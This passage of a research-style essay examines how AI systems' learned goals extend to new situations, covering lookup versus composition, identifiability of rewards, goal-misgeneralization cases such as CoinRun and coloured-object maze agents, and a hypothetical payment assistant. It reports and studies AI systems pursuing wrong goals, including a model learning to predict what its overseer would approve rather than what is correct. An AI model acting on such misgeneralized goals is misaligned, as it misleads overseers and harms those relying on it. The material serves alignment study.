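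But a decoder only shows that information is present. If someone asks the small image generator for a blue ring, a decoder can read "blue" and "ring" as soon as the words enter the network, and it could do so even if the rest of the network only looked up the most similar training drawing. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that if a model solves nearly all the tasks in a family, and the tasks are different enough, someone could work out the parts of each task from the model's behaviour. The parts are therefore recoverable in some form from any such model, whatever its mechanism. A simple linear formula can recover them from the activations, which is more informative, but even this doesn't show that later layers use them.

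Failing to read a part is also weak evidence that it is absent. The logit lens detects information only in a form close to the model's output vocabulary, so it could miss Scorsese if the model represents him in some other way. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second reading method, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A better test is to change the internal representation of one part and see how the output changes. If replacing the representation of "blue" with that of "red" turns the blue ring red and leaves its shape alone, the generator uses colour as a separate part. If the drawing doesn't change, the readable "blue" did not determine the ring's colour. Khandelwal and Pavlick intervened on the intermediate steps in their models and report that these steps affected the answers. They expect models that compute the intermediate step to be better at new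 combinations, but they did not test this.

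## Why the distinction matters for goals, and how the tests carry over

An AI system that takes actions also meets combinations that its training didn't include. If its goal extends to them by lookup, its safety depends on how well the training scenarios represent the situations it will meet. A goal that extends through parts makes the system's behaviour easier to predict, but one wrong part affects every situation that contains it.

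Suppose the situations a system can face differ only in 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether a request is urgent and whether an action can be undone, giving 2²⁰, or about a million, possible situations. If each feature adds a fixed amount to the system's tendency to act, 21 numbers describe its behaviour completely, one for each feature plus a starting value. If each of the 190 pairs of features can also have its own effect, the total is 211. With reliable measurements, a tester could work out these numbers from 21 or 211 well-chosen situations and predict the system's behaviour in the others. For a system that works purely by lookup, the tester would need to know which trained case it treats as nearest in each of the million situations.

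Errors also spread differently. A wrong value for one feature affects half of the million situations, but correcting that value would fix all of them at once. A wrong entry in a lookup table affects only the situations nearest to that entry.

Developers have already run into problems with coverage. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training Anthropic's Claude on scenarios similar to a safety test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not in separate audits. They suspect that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about AI.

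### One new payment, several predictions

A hypothetical assistant pays a company's suppliers. Before each payment, it runs checks such as comparing the invoice with the order or confirming the account number by phone. Its training covers three of the four possible kinds of payment.

| | Bank can reverse the payment | Bank can't reverse the payment |
|---|---|---|
| No hurry | 4 checks | 8 checks |
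| Urgent | 2 checks | Not in training |

The assistant then receives an urgent request for a payment that the bank can't reverse. How many checks it runs depends on how its goal extends to this case.

| How the goal extends | Checks before the new payment |
|---|---|
| Lookup, if the nearest case is the other urgent payment | 2 |
| Lookup, if the nearest case is the other irreversible payment | 8 |
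| A sum of feature values (4 − 2 for urgency + 4 for irreversibility) | 6 |
| A rule that urgency halves the number of checks | 4 |
| A rule that urgency matters only if the bank can reverse the payment | 8 |
| A rule that urgent, irreversible requests suggest fraud | More than 8 |

The additive models of Lippl and Stachenfeld would produce the sum. The last three rows are rules with interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. All six possibilities fit the three trained cases perfectly. Nothing in those cases suggests the fraud rule, so it would have to come from elsewhere, such as text about scams.

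A result of 8 checks wouldn't distinguish lookup from the rule that ignores urgency. To tell them apart, the tester could make the new request look more like the urgent payments from training in ways that shouldn't matter, such as by using the same supplier and similar wording. The number of checks should eventually drop to 2 under lookup but stay at 8 under the rule.

### Translating the tests

Each of the main tests for text and images has a counterpart for goals.

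| Test | What it compares for text or images | What it compares for goals |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction with matched controls | How readily a model reproduces training passages and similar passages it never saw | How often a system shows the trained behaviour in training scenarios and in similar ones it never saw |
| Nearest-neighbour prediction | A generated image and the closest training image | Behaviour in a new situation and the response trained for the closest scenario |
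| Removal of training data | Outputs of models trained with and without an example | Behaviour of systems trained with and without a group of scenarios |
| Held-out combinations | The output and the combination requested | Behaviour where two separately trained considerations meet, and the predictions of lookup, a sum and other rules |

For goals, a nearest-neighbour check tests whether the closest training scenario predicts behaviour in new situations better than any rule based on features. If it does, that is evidence of lookup. But the tester has to choose a measure of similarity. Two payments can be alike in wording, amount or supplier, and the system may rely on something else entirely. Dai and Gifford's removal experiments also showed that the training examples most similar to an output aren't necessarily the ones that influenced it.

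Developers can directly test how training scenarios influence an answer by removing some of them. Suppose they retrain the payment assistant without any urgent payments. If it had been adding feature values, it would no longer have a value for urgency, so its answer for the new payment should rise from 6 to 8. If it had been copying the other irreversible payment, its answer should stay at 8. Removing only one urgent payment would probably change little in either case, because the assistant would learn the same thing from the others, so the developers have to remove the whole group.

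### A matched comparison for behaviour

Suppose developers apply the extraction test to goals by writing 2,000 scenarios in the same way and randomly choosing 1,000 for training. The other 1,000 are the matched controls. For two possible results, the table gives the share of scenarios in which the system shows the trained behaviour.

| | Both sets, before training | Trained scenarios, after training | Matched untrained scenarios, after training |
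|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 20% | 90% | 85% |
| Second result | 20% | 90% | 30% |

In both cases, training raised the rate in trained scenarios by 70 percentage points. In the first case, the rate in untrained scenarios rose by 65 points, so 93% of the improvement carried over. In the second, it rose by 10 points, so only 14% carried over, which suggests that the system mostly learned how to respond to the trained scenarios.

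The rate before training matters. If the system had already shown the behaviour in 80% of both sets, final rates of 90% and 85% would mean that only half of a small improvement carried over. The number of scenarios matters too. With 1,000 in each set, the 95% range for a 5-point gap is about 2 to 8 points, but with 100 it is about −4 to 14, so there might be no gap. To find which individual scenarios the system memorized, a tester could apply the conformal test to the probability of the trained behaviour in each.

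Even the first result doesn't prove composition. Matched controls resemble the training scenarios by design, so a system that works by lookup may handle them well. Suppose a system chooses between two actions and is right in 90% of the training scenarios. In each untrained scenario, it copies its response to the closest training scenario, which calls for the same action 94% of the time. In those cases, the copied response is right 90% of the time. In the other 6%, it is right only if the original response was wrong, which happens 10% of the time. The system's overall accuracy is 0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.10, or about 85%.

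A small gap is therefore good evidence that the system didn't just memorize individual scenarios, but the system may still be looking up similar ones. To find out, the tester needs situations like the urgent, irreversible payment, where the closest training scenario and a rule based on parts predict different behaviour.

### When there is no agreed right answer

Anyone can see whether a drawing shows a blue ring, but reasonable people could disagree about how many checks an urgent, irreversible payment needs, even if they agreed about the three trained cases.

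In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) produced more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. The researchers gave the requests to 12 leading language models and used another model to score how strongly each response favoured each value. In more than 70,000 cases, the responses differed substantially across most of the models.

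Written rules still left room for disagreement. Three AI models judged whether responses from OpenAI's models complied with the company's published specification. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time, when chance alone would have produced agreement nearly half the time (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). The requests were meant to force conflicts, so disagreement is probably much rarer in ordinary use, but a test of how goals combine needs such conflicts.

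The tester can still ask which hypothesis predicts what the system does. If the payment assistant runs 6 checks, that supports the sum hypothesis, whether or not 6 checks are enough. The test measures only how the goal extends to new cases, so someone still has to decide whether the resulting behaviour is acceptable.

### Competence and unknown parts

When the networks studied by Liang and colleagues drew several dots instead of one, the extra dots showed how the networks had combined their training pictures. We often learn much less about a goal from a failed action. If the payment assistant runs no checks because it can't open the supplier's website, we learn nothing about how it weighs urgency against irreversibility.

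For this reason, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, build competence into their definition of goal misgeneralization. The agent has to perform optimally on the training objective in training, and in the new situations it has to perform very badly on that objective but optimally on some other one. Real agents are rarely optimal at anything, so in practice a tester needs to measure ability separately. The tester can, for example, explicitly tell the assistant to run all 8 checks on the new payment. If it can, its failure to run them unprompted probably isn't due to a lack of skill.

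The parts of a goal are also harder to identify than the parts of a picture. In the coloured-shape experiments, the researchers chose the colours and shapes. The payment assistant's developers may think they trained it to respond to urgency, but it may have learned to respond to the word "urgent", to short deadlines or to anxious suppliers. A held-out combination of urgency and irreversibility tests composition only if the assistant uses those as separate parts. If it has learned "urgent request from a regular supplier" as a single unit, an urgent request from a new supplier is unfamiliar even when the payment can be reversed.

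### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The central difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which is called the identifiability problem. The most extreme case is a reward of zero for everything, which fits any behaviour because it makes every action equally good.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of an agent whose rewards in four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The two sets of rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment, so they are the same goal in different units. The ambiguity matters when two sets of rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environments we have observed but different behaviour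 elsewhere.

The maze with red doors is a simple case. Let *d* be the value the agent places on reaching a door and *r* the value it places on reaching something red. Every door in training is red, so even if we could measure exactly how much the agent values reaching one, we would learn only the sum *d* + *r*, say 1.

| *d* | *r* | Choice between a blue door and a red object that isn't a door |
|---|---|---|
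| 1 | 0 | Blue door |
| 0 | 1 | Red object |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No preference |
| 3 | −2 | Blue door, and the agent avoids red objects |

Watching the agent in another thousand mazes with red doors would only confirm that *d* + *r* = 1. A maze with a blue door gives a different equation, and the two together determine both values. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) reaches a similar result for a simple class of control problems. One agent's behaviour narrows the possible rewards to a line. A second agent with the same reward gives another line if its actions have different effects or it discounts future rewards differently. The reward is where the two lines cross, but if they are parallel, the second agent doesn't help.

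Held-out combinations therefore test whether a goal generalizes through its parts and help identify what those parts are. Cases where the current explanation fails are especially useful. *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies this idea to language models by focusing on comparisons between responses where the inferred reward is wrong or uncertain, which shrinks the set of rewards that fit.

Testing an agent in new environments still leaves some ambiguity about its goals, because inferring goals from behaviour also requires an assumption about how the agent pursues them. An agent that heads for a red object may want red objects, or it may want doors and mistake the object for one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most methods assume the agent is close to optimal. A method could instead infer both the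 reward and how the agent pursues it, but they cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that this always allows some useless explanations that fit the behaviour, even if the method favours simple explanations.

Knowing the goal may not be enough to predict behaviour either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best average outcome. It has learned exactly how each treatment works in its training environment. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Two models of the disease fit all the training data. The table gives the share of good outcomes under each model, which follows from the models' equations.

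| | Treatment A | Treatment B | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The goal is the same throughout, but the AI's choice depends on which model it has learned, and an observer can't tell which from its behaviour in training. Across the models that fit that behaviour, B could be anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than A to 80 points better, so the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues also show that observers can sometimes rule out a choice, and that this is generally easier when the new condition was already common in training. So even an agent that reasons from a full model of its world is easier to predict in conditions its training covered well.

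Friedl and colleagues prove a matching result about training. If two goals lead to the same optimal behaviour in every training environment, a training method that could produce any agent that behaves optimally there may produce one with the wrong goal. They illustrate this with a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the system could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when the code contains an error too subtle for the engineer to notice.

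The proof shows that the wrong goal is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and earlier training can change which one a model learns. Anthropic describes an experiment in which two models were first trained on different documents. One model's documents explained a set of cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other's explained the same preferences by pro-American values. Both models were then trained on identical examples of the preferences, and each extended them to new cases according to the value in its own documents.

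A goal can pass every test of composition and still be the wrong one. The goal "say what the engineer would say" applies to new programs as readily as "say whether the code is correct". Suppose the payment assistant makes fewer checks when a supplier claims a payment is urgent, and in training every such claim was true. It might combine that claim consistently with irreversibility, large amounts and new suppliers. A fraudster could then reduce the number of checks on any payment by calling it urgent. The mistake would be easier to predict because the assistant composes, but it would also affect more payments.

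### Which errors get corrected

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that training corrects errors in goals less than errors in ability. A wrong belief leads to wrong predictions, which training can detect and fix, but a goal that matches the training objective in every training case and differs from it elsewhere causes no such failure. Yudkowsky adds that a fairly simple set of principles explains why intelligence works in many different settings, and that no similarly simple core exists for having the goals that developers intend. He concludes that as AI systems become more general, their abilities will extend to new situations further than their intended goals do.

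If the payment assistant misreads account numbers, payments will bounce. That gets in the way of almost any goal it might have, so a capable assistant has a reason to find and fix the problem itself. But suppose it has learned to keep suppliers happy when its developers wanted it to pay only what the company owes. The payments go through, and nothing has gone wrong by the assistant's own standard. Someone else would have to catch the error by comparing the payments with the company's interests.

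Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction and produced people who can travel to the Moon but don't try to have as many descendants as possible. This is one case, and natural selection differs from AI training in many ways. Developers can examine a system, change its training data and try again. They also train models on people's judgments, which corrects errors in goals directly, but only where people can recognize the error, as in the example of the engineer and the subtle bug.

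The strongest reply is that a model may learn good values from the same data it uses to learn about the world. Beren Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), argues that judging an outcome is usually much easier than bringing it about, as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are often small additions to a network that has already learned far more. People also write about their values constantly, so a model that learns to predict text learns a lot about those values. And a system unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad, while uncertainty about how to achieve something is harder to deal with.

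If this is right, training only has to connect the model's behaviour to a concept of human values that the model already has, rather than build up those values from a limited number of scenarios. This is a good answer to the worry that human values are too complicated to learn, but a less convincing answer to the identifiability problem, because a model that has read most of the web also has a concept of what its raters approve of. More text would improve its understanding of both concepts without determining which one guides its actions. Millidge accepts that a system trained hard against a reward model may find outcomes that the reward model scores wrongly, and that it isn't fully clear how to instil values in an agent.

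The experimental evidence is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) reports that rewarding beneficial behaviour improved results on 44 of 53 tests unlike the training data. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI) reports that the effects of a different method weakened as the tests became less like the training data.

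In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI's motivations can differ from human values as long as they produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs the AI actually meets, meaning those that give it an opportunity to act against its developers. This standard is much easier to meet, but training still can't cover the most dangerous inputs because, as Yudkowsky points out, developers can't let a system do catastrophic things and correct it afterwards. Its behaviour on those inputs has to extend from safer training cases, whether the system looks up similar cases or combines parts it has learned.

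## Goals of agents trained in mazes

Simple video games are convenient for studying how learned goals generalize, because researchers can change one thing about a level and see where an agent goes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used a game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

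Software generated the levels at random, so the agents can't simply have stored a route for each one. They had learned something that worked in new levels, which could have been "move right" or "reach the wall", but not "get the coin". To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, and in all 114 cases where it got that far, it kept going right. However, the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The same training had therefore produced different wrong goals in two parts of the system.

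Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents miss it much less often during testing.

### Other early cases

Langosco and colleagues also built the first two cases in this table. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, added the other three.

| Task | Training | Change at test | Behaviour at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
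| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |
| Collect apples and avoid monsters | 25 steps, with monsters almost always present | 200 steps, often with no monsters left | Kept collecting shields it no longer needed |
| Visit coloured spheres in the right order | A partner that knows the order | A partner that uses a wrong order | Followed the partner and lost reward |
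| Work out sums, asking for unknown values | Ten examples in a prompt, each with two unknowns | Sums with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2 | Asked "What's 6?" before answering |

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system could have pursued the intended goal in the new situation. When they turned the sphere agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, so that was a failure of ability. With the misleading partner, the agent moved skilfully through the obstacles while collecting penalties it could observe, so that was goal misgeneralization.

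The monster case shows that training can do little to correct a wrong goal. The agent earned rewards for apples but never for picking up a shield. But monsters were nearly always around in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always preferred shields did about as well as one that preferred them only when it needed protection. Agents trained for 100 steps encountered situations without monsters and learned the intended goal.

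The system in the sums case was a language model with 280 billion parameters. It handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, so it wasn't just repeating the pattern of two questions in its examples. A rule such as "ask at least one question, then answer" fits its behaviour better.

Shah and colleagues designed many of their cases to go wrong, so the cases are weak evidence of how often goals misgeneralize in practice. To fix the problem with more varied training, developers have to know which kind of variety is missing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a training objective that gives rare situations more weight. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, an agent that ignores the coin loses little average reward, but its regret in that level is large.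 Minimizing the largest expected regret therefore requires keeping regret low in that level too. The paper proves that this objective rules out goal misgeneralization in its formal setting, while approximately maximizing average reward doesn't. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they didn't always find a policy that met the objective.

### Choosing between two objects

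In May 2026, researchers reported a more systematic experiment, which aimed to predict from a description of an agent's training how its goal would generalize. Each agent was a convolutional network with 4.8 million parameters that took an image of an 8-by-8 maze as input and learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. The training objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Some agents trained on one object, and others trained on one and then another. Some mazes also contained a distractor, a second object that wasn't the goal.

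For the tests, the researchers added the colour green and two shapes, circles and hollow diamonds. Four colours and six shapes give 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. They put each agent in mazes containing one pair at a time and recorded how often it reached each object or neither. Their first analysis covered 108 agents and their second covered 298.

To summarize an agent's choices, the researchers gave each object an Elo score, as used in chess. A 400-point lead means the agent prefers the higher-scoring object by ten to one. Excluding near-ties, scores fitted to three-quarters of the object pairs predicted the agent's preferences in the remaining quarter with 89.73% accuracy.

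This is good evidence that the agents had consistent preferences, but not that they composed those preferences from colours and shapes. Each object had its own score, and an object in a held-out pair had typically appeared in about 17 other pairs used for fitting, so a table of 24 unrelated scores could have passed the same test.

Agents trained on an object usually also preferred other objects that shared one of its features. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

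Agents also kept earlier goals after further training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two training objects shared a feature, the second round of training made the agent value that feature more, and the agent learned to value the new feature less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent that had already learned to go to red objects had less need to learn about crosses when trained on a red cross.

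### Values as sums over features

The researchers explained these patterns with a small model that simulates training. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on an object raises its value until it reaches a target. The split of this increase between colour and shape depends on their saliency, which represents how readily the network learns each feature.

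Write *g* for the training object, *o* for any other object, and *K*(*o*, *g*) for the overlap between them. In the simplest version, the overlap is the sum of the squared saliencies of the features they share. The squares arise because saliency enters twice, once in how fast training changes a feature's hidden variable and once in how much that variable adds to the object's value. After training on *g*:

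new value of *o* = old value of *o* + (target − old value of *g*) × *K*(*o*, *g*) / *K*(*g*, *g*)

Suppose the squared saliency is 4 for every shape and 1 for every colour, and all values start at 0. An agent trains on a red cross until the cross's value is 5. The red cross's overlap with itself is 4 + 1 = 5. A blue cross shares only the shape, so its overlap with the red cross is 4, and its value rises by 5 × 4/5 = 4. The table compares this agent with one that values only the exact object from training.

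| Object | Sum of feature values | Exact object only |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 5 | 5 |
| Blue cross | 4 | 0 |
| Red ring | 1 | 0 |
| Blue ring | 0 | 0 |

The model turns values into choices by giving each object a weight of *e*^value and "neither" a weight of 1. For the agent with feature values, in a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, the weights are about 54.6 for the cross, 2.7 for the ring and 1 for "neither", so it reaches the blue cross about 94% of the time. The agent that values only the red cross is indifferent among the other three objects.

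The same formula reproduces the effects of earlier training. Suppose an agent trains on a red ring first, which gives "ring" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. A red cross then already has a value of 1, so training on it adds only 4 more, 0.8 to "red" and 3.2 to "cross". The agent ends up with 1.8 for "red", 4 for "ring" and 3.2 for "cross". An agent trained only on the red cross would have 1 for "red" and 4 for "cross". Training on the ring first therefore makes "red" stronger and "cross" weaker, and the agent still prefers a blue ring to a blue cross. If the order were reversed, it would prefer the blue cross. If the second object were a blue cross, which shares no feature with the red ring, the order wouldn't matter.

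The fitted saliencies explain why the agents treated crosses and diamonds differently. The squared saliencies are 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another. For example, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, and training on crosses lowers the value of rings. With those effects included, about two-thirds of what an agent learns from a red cross goes to "cross", but only about 44% of what it learns from a red diamond goes to "diamond".

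This gives new shapes a value too, but the model can't predict that value, or how agents will treat the shape, until someone tests it. The model's figures for circles, for example, come from choices that involved circles.

### How much the features explain

The researchers compared several versions of the model by their loss, which measures how far the predicted rates of the three outcomes (one object, the other or neither) are from the observed rates, with zero meaning a perfect match.

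| Prediction | Fitted numbers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for each outcome | 0 | 0.3679 |
| Separate value for every object, fitted to each agent | 7,152 | 0.0921 |
| Separate value for every feature, fitted to each agent | 2,980 | 0.1247 |
| Full model, which predicts feature values from training | 57 | 0.1513 |
| Same, ignoring the order of training | 57 | 0.1534 |
| Same, using only the last training object | 57 | 0.2041 |
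| No effect of one feature on another | 12 | 0.1765 |
| No such effect, but with interactions between features | 67 | 0.1605 |

The rows that fit each agent separately are the best evidence on whether an agent values an object as the sum of its features. Giving every object its own value cuts the loss by 0.2758 compared with guessing. Giving every feature a value cuts it by 0.2432, or 88% as much, with 10 numbers per agent instead of 24. Sums therefore account for most of the agents' preferences but not all. Some of the remaining gap may come from the extra numbers fitting noise, but some probably reflects agents that valued a combination of features more or less than the sum of its parts.

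The version with interactions allows for this, because it can give "red cross" a value beyond those of "red" and "cross". It did worse than the full model, but it also lacked the effects of one feature on another, which the researchers had removed to keep the number of fitted values down. Of the two versions without those effects, the one with interactions had a lower loss (0.1605 versus 0.1765), including on held-out training histories (0.1637 versus 0.1786). When the researchers ignored runs in which the agent reached neither object, though, its loss was slightly higher. No version had both interactions and the effects of one feature on another, so the comparison doesn't settle how much interactions matter.

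The full model's main achievement is predicting agents' behavior from their training. When fitted only to agents trained on one object, it had a loss of 0.1851 on agents trained on two, compared with 0.3776 for guessing. It also generalized from mazes without distractors to mazes with them. On the full data, it correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in 87.71% of cases, or 79.03% excluding runs in which the agent reached neither.

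### The same values from a lookup

The update formula for an agent that sums values over features also describes lookup. The fraction *K*(*o*, *g*) / *K*(*g*, *g*) measures how similar a new object is to the training object. A blue cross is 80% similar to a red cross, so it gets 80% of the value. An agent that stored "red cross, value 5" and valued every other object by its similarity to that memory would make the same choices as the agent with separate values for "red" and "cross".

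This also holds for more than one training object. The agent trained on a red ring and then a red cross behaves as if it had stored the red ring with a weight of 1 and the red cross with a weight of 0.8. To value a blue ring, it multiplies each weight by that object's overlap with the blue ring and adds the results, which gives 1 × 4 + 0.8 × 0 = 4. For a blue cross, the sum is 1 × 0 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The feature model gave the same values.

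The equivalence is an old result in mathematics. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace it to the 1960s and apply it to the linear layers of modern networks. A linear layer multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W*. Each step of training adds to *W* the product of an error signal *e*ₜ and the training input *x*ₜ. After training, the layer's output is therefore:

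*Wx* = *W*₀*x* + sum over all training steps of *e*ₜ × (similarity of *x*ₜ to *x*)

Here *W*₀ is the table before training, and similarity is the dot product, which multiplies corresponding entries and adds the results. The left side applies a compact set of learned weights, while the right side compares the new input with every training input the layer has received, and both always give the same output. The result holds exactly for each linear layer but not for a whole network, because other operations come between the layers.

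If agents' values are sums over features, their choices can't show whether the goal extends to other objects by graded lookup or through parts. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, so a tester who knows the saliencies can use whichever is more convenient. The experiment is evidence against a goal tied to one exact object, because the agents' preferences among other objects followed those objects' features.

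### Tests that could separate them

Lookup and feature values can give different predictions if similarity isn't a simple sum. Psychologists have studied this in animals. *Indicators of Early and Late Processing Reveal the Importance of Within-Trial-Time* explains that in elemental theories an animal learns a value for each part of a scene, while in configural theories it learns about the scene as a whole. *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning* describes a well-known configural theory by Pearce, in which the animal stores every pattern it has met and responds to a new one with a weighted sum over those patterns.

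Suppose an agent has stored a red cross with a value of 5 and values other objects in proportion to their similarity to it. A different colour multiplies the similarity by 0.8, and a different shape multiplies it by 0.2. The blue cross is then worth 4 and the red ring 1, as before, but the blue ring is worth 5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.8 instead of 0. If values are sums over features, the red cross and the blue ring together must be worth as much as the blue cross and the red ring, but here the totals are 5.8 and 5. A tester could check this balance for many sets of four objects.

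Another test is to train an agent to approach some objects and avoid others. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, devised the test for systems that sort items into categories, but it would also work in a maze. Suppose an agent gains reward for red objects and loses it for blue ones, and the tester wants to know what the agent will do with a red ring.

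| Training | Rewarded | Penalized |
|---|---|---|
| No rings | Red cross | Blue cross |
| Rings only in blue | Red cross | Blue cross, blue ring |

An agent that has learned the rule about colour should approach the red ring whether or not it saw the blue ring in training. An agent that only compares the red ring with each stored object should approach it if it has never seen a ring, but hesitate if it has seen the blue one, because the red ring resembles a rewarded object in colour and a penalized one in shape. The drop between the two conditions measures reliance on stored examples. Dasgupta and colleagues also include a condition in which colour and shape predict the category equally well, which shows whether the learner finds one feature easier than the other.

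An additive model behaves like the rule here because it can give red a value of 1, blue a value of −1 and both shapes 0. These values fit all the training objects and make the red ring worth 1. We can still describe this model as a lookup, but one in which the stored blue ring has a weight of zero. The test therefore distinguishes a lookup that gives each example its full weight from one whose weights were adjusted together during training.

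Ordinary networks relied heavily on examples in this test. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a network to judge whether film reviews were positive, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. It got 84% of the test reviews right when no training review contained the word, but only 30.1% when the word appeared in training reviews of one kind. With photographs of faces, discarding a whole group of training pictures raised one network's accuracy on the missing combination from about 60% to 75%. These networks sorted inputs and didn't pursue goals, but these results suggest that maze agents trained on contrasting objects might look less additive than agents trained mostly on one object at a time.

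The clearest test would use a goal that no sum of features can express. Suppose a maze contains a cross and a ring, and the cross earns a reward only on a grey floor and the ring only on a white one. An agent that just sums feature values adds the same amount to both objects for the floor, so its preference between them can't change when the floor does. Lippl and Stachenfeld's proof about additive models covers the same kind of failure. An agent that learns this task must somehow represent combinations of object and floor.

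Rats can learn tasks like this. *Diminished acquired equivalence yet good discrimination performance in older participants* describes an experiment by Honey and Ward-Robinson in which a tone signalled food in two boxes and a click signalled it in two others. Neither the sound nor the box alone predicted food, but the rats learned when to expect it. Further training then gave results that standard theories of stored combinations had not predicted.

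An agent that passed the floor test might have learned a rule or stored whole situations. To tell which, the tester could show green objects only on grey floors in training and then put them on a white floor. An agent that learned the rule would go to the green ring. An agent that compares whole situations would also be drawn to the green cross, because it earned a reward before.

*Multitask learning over shared subspaces* reports an experiment in which people first learned values for features and later switched to values for whole objects. If agents make the same switch, testing them early in training could give the wrong idea of how their goals will extend.

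Researchers can also change an agent's internal representations. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports finding representations of the goal inside a maze agent and using them to steer it towards chosen squares. The agent was harder to steer to squares far from its path to the top right corner. A similar intervention on colour alone could show whether an agent represents colour separately from shape, which its choices may not reveal.

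### Colour, shape and random seeds

The finding that shape usually counts for more than colour seems to conflict with an earlier one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that colour influenced its choice more than shape did.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They noticed that shrinking the image for the network hid the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects and simplified the maze, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But many preferred a green line to the yellow gem, which looks like a preference for shape.

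This seems to happen because the network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent can learn to find the yellow line using either channel. If it uses green, a green line looks much like the original goal. Which channel it uses can depend on the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. In mazes with black backgrounds, agents' preferences between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preferences between the yellow gem and the red line. What many of these agents learned is therefore better described in terms of channels than colours.

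Some differences between seeds were much rarer. Among 512 agents trained the same way to reach a white line, just one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

This matters for the 2026 experiment, which used one seed for each agent. The researchers argue that their many similar training histories partly make up for this, since each feature appears in many of them. That argument supports their averages better than it supports a prediction about any single agent. They also used one network design, one training algorithm, one kind of maze and at most two stages of training, and they attribute the preference for shape to the convolutional network. They assume that values add up, which suits objects they built from a colour and a shape, but they acknowledge that this assumption may fail for goals with a more complicated structure.

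## Trained objectives in language models

The maze agents learned their goals from little except mazes, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about honest accountants, con artists and dictators before developers train it to act as an assistant. This later stage, called post-training, shapes the model's behaviour with example conversations and rewards. What the model learns there could extend to new situations by lookup or by recombination. A third possibility is that post-training strengthens a broad trait or a persona, meaning a character that the model can already portray. The character's other habits would then appear along with the trained one.

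### Recovering post-training examples

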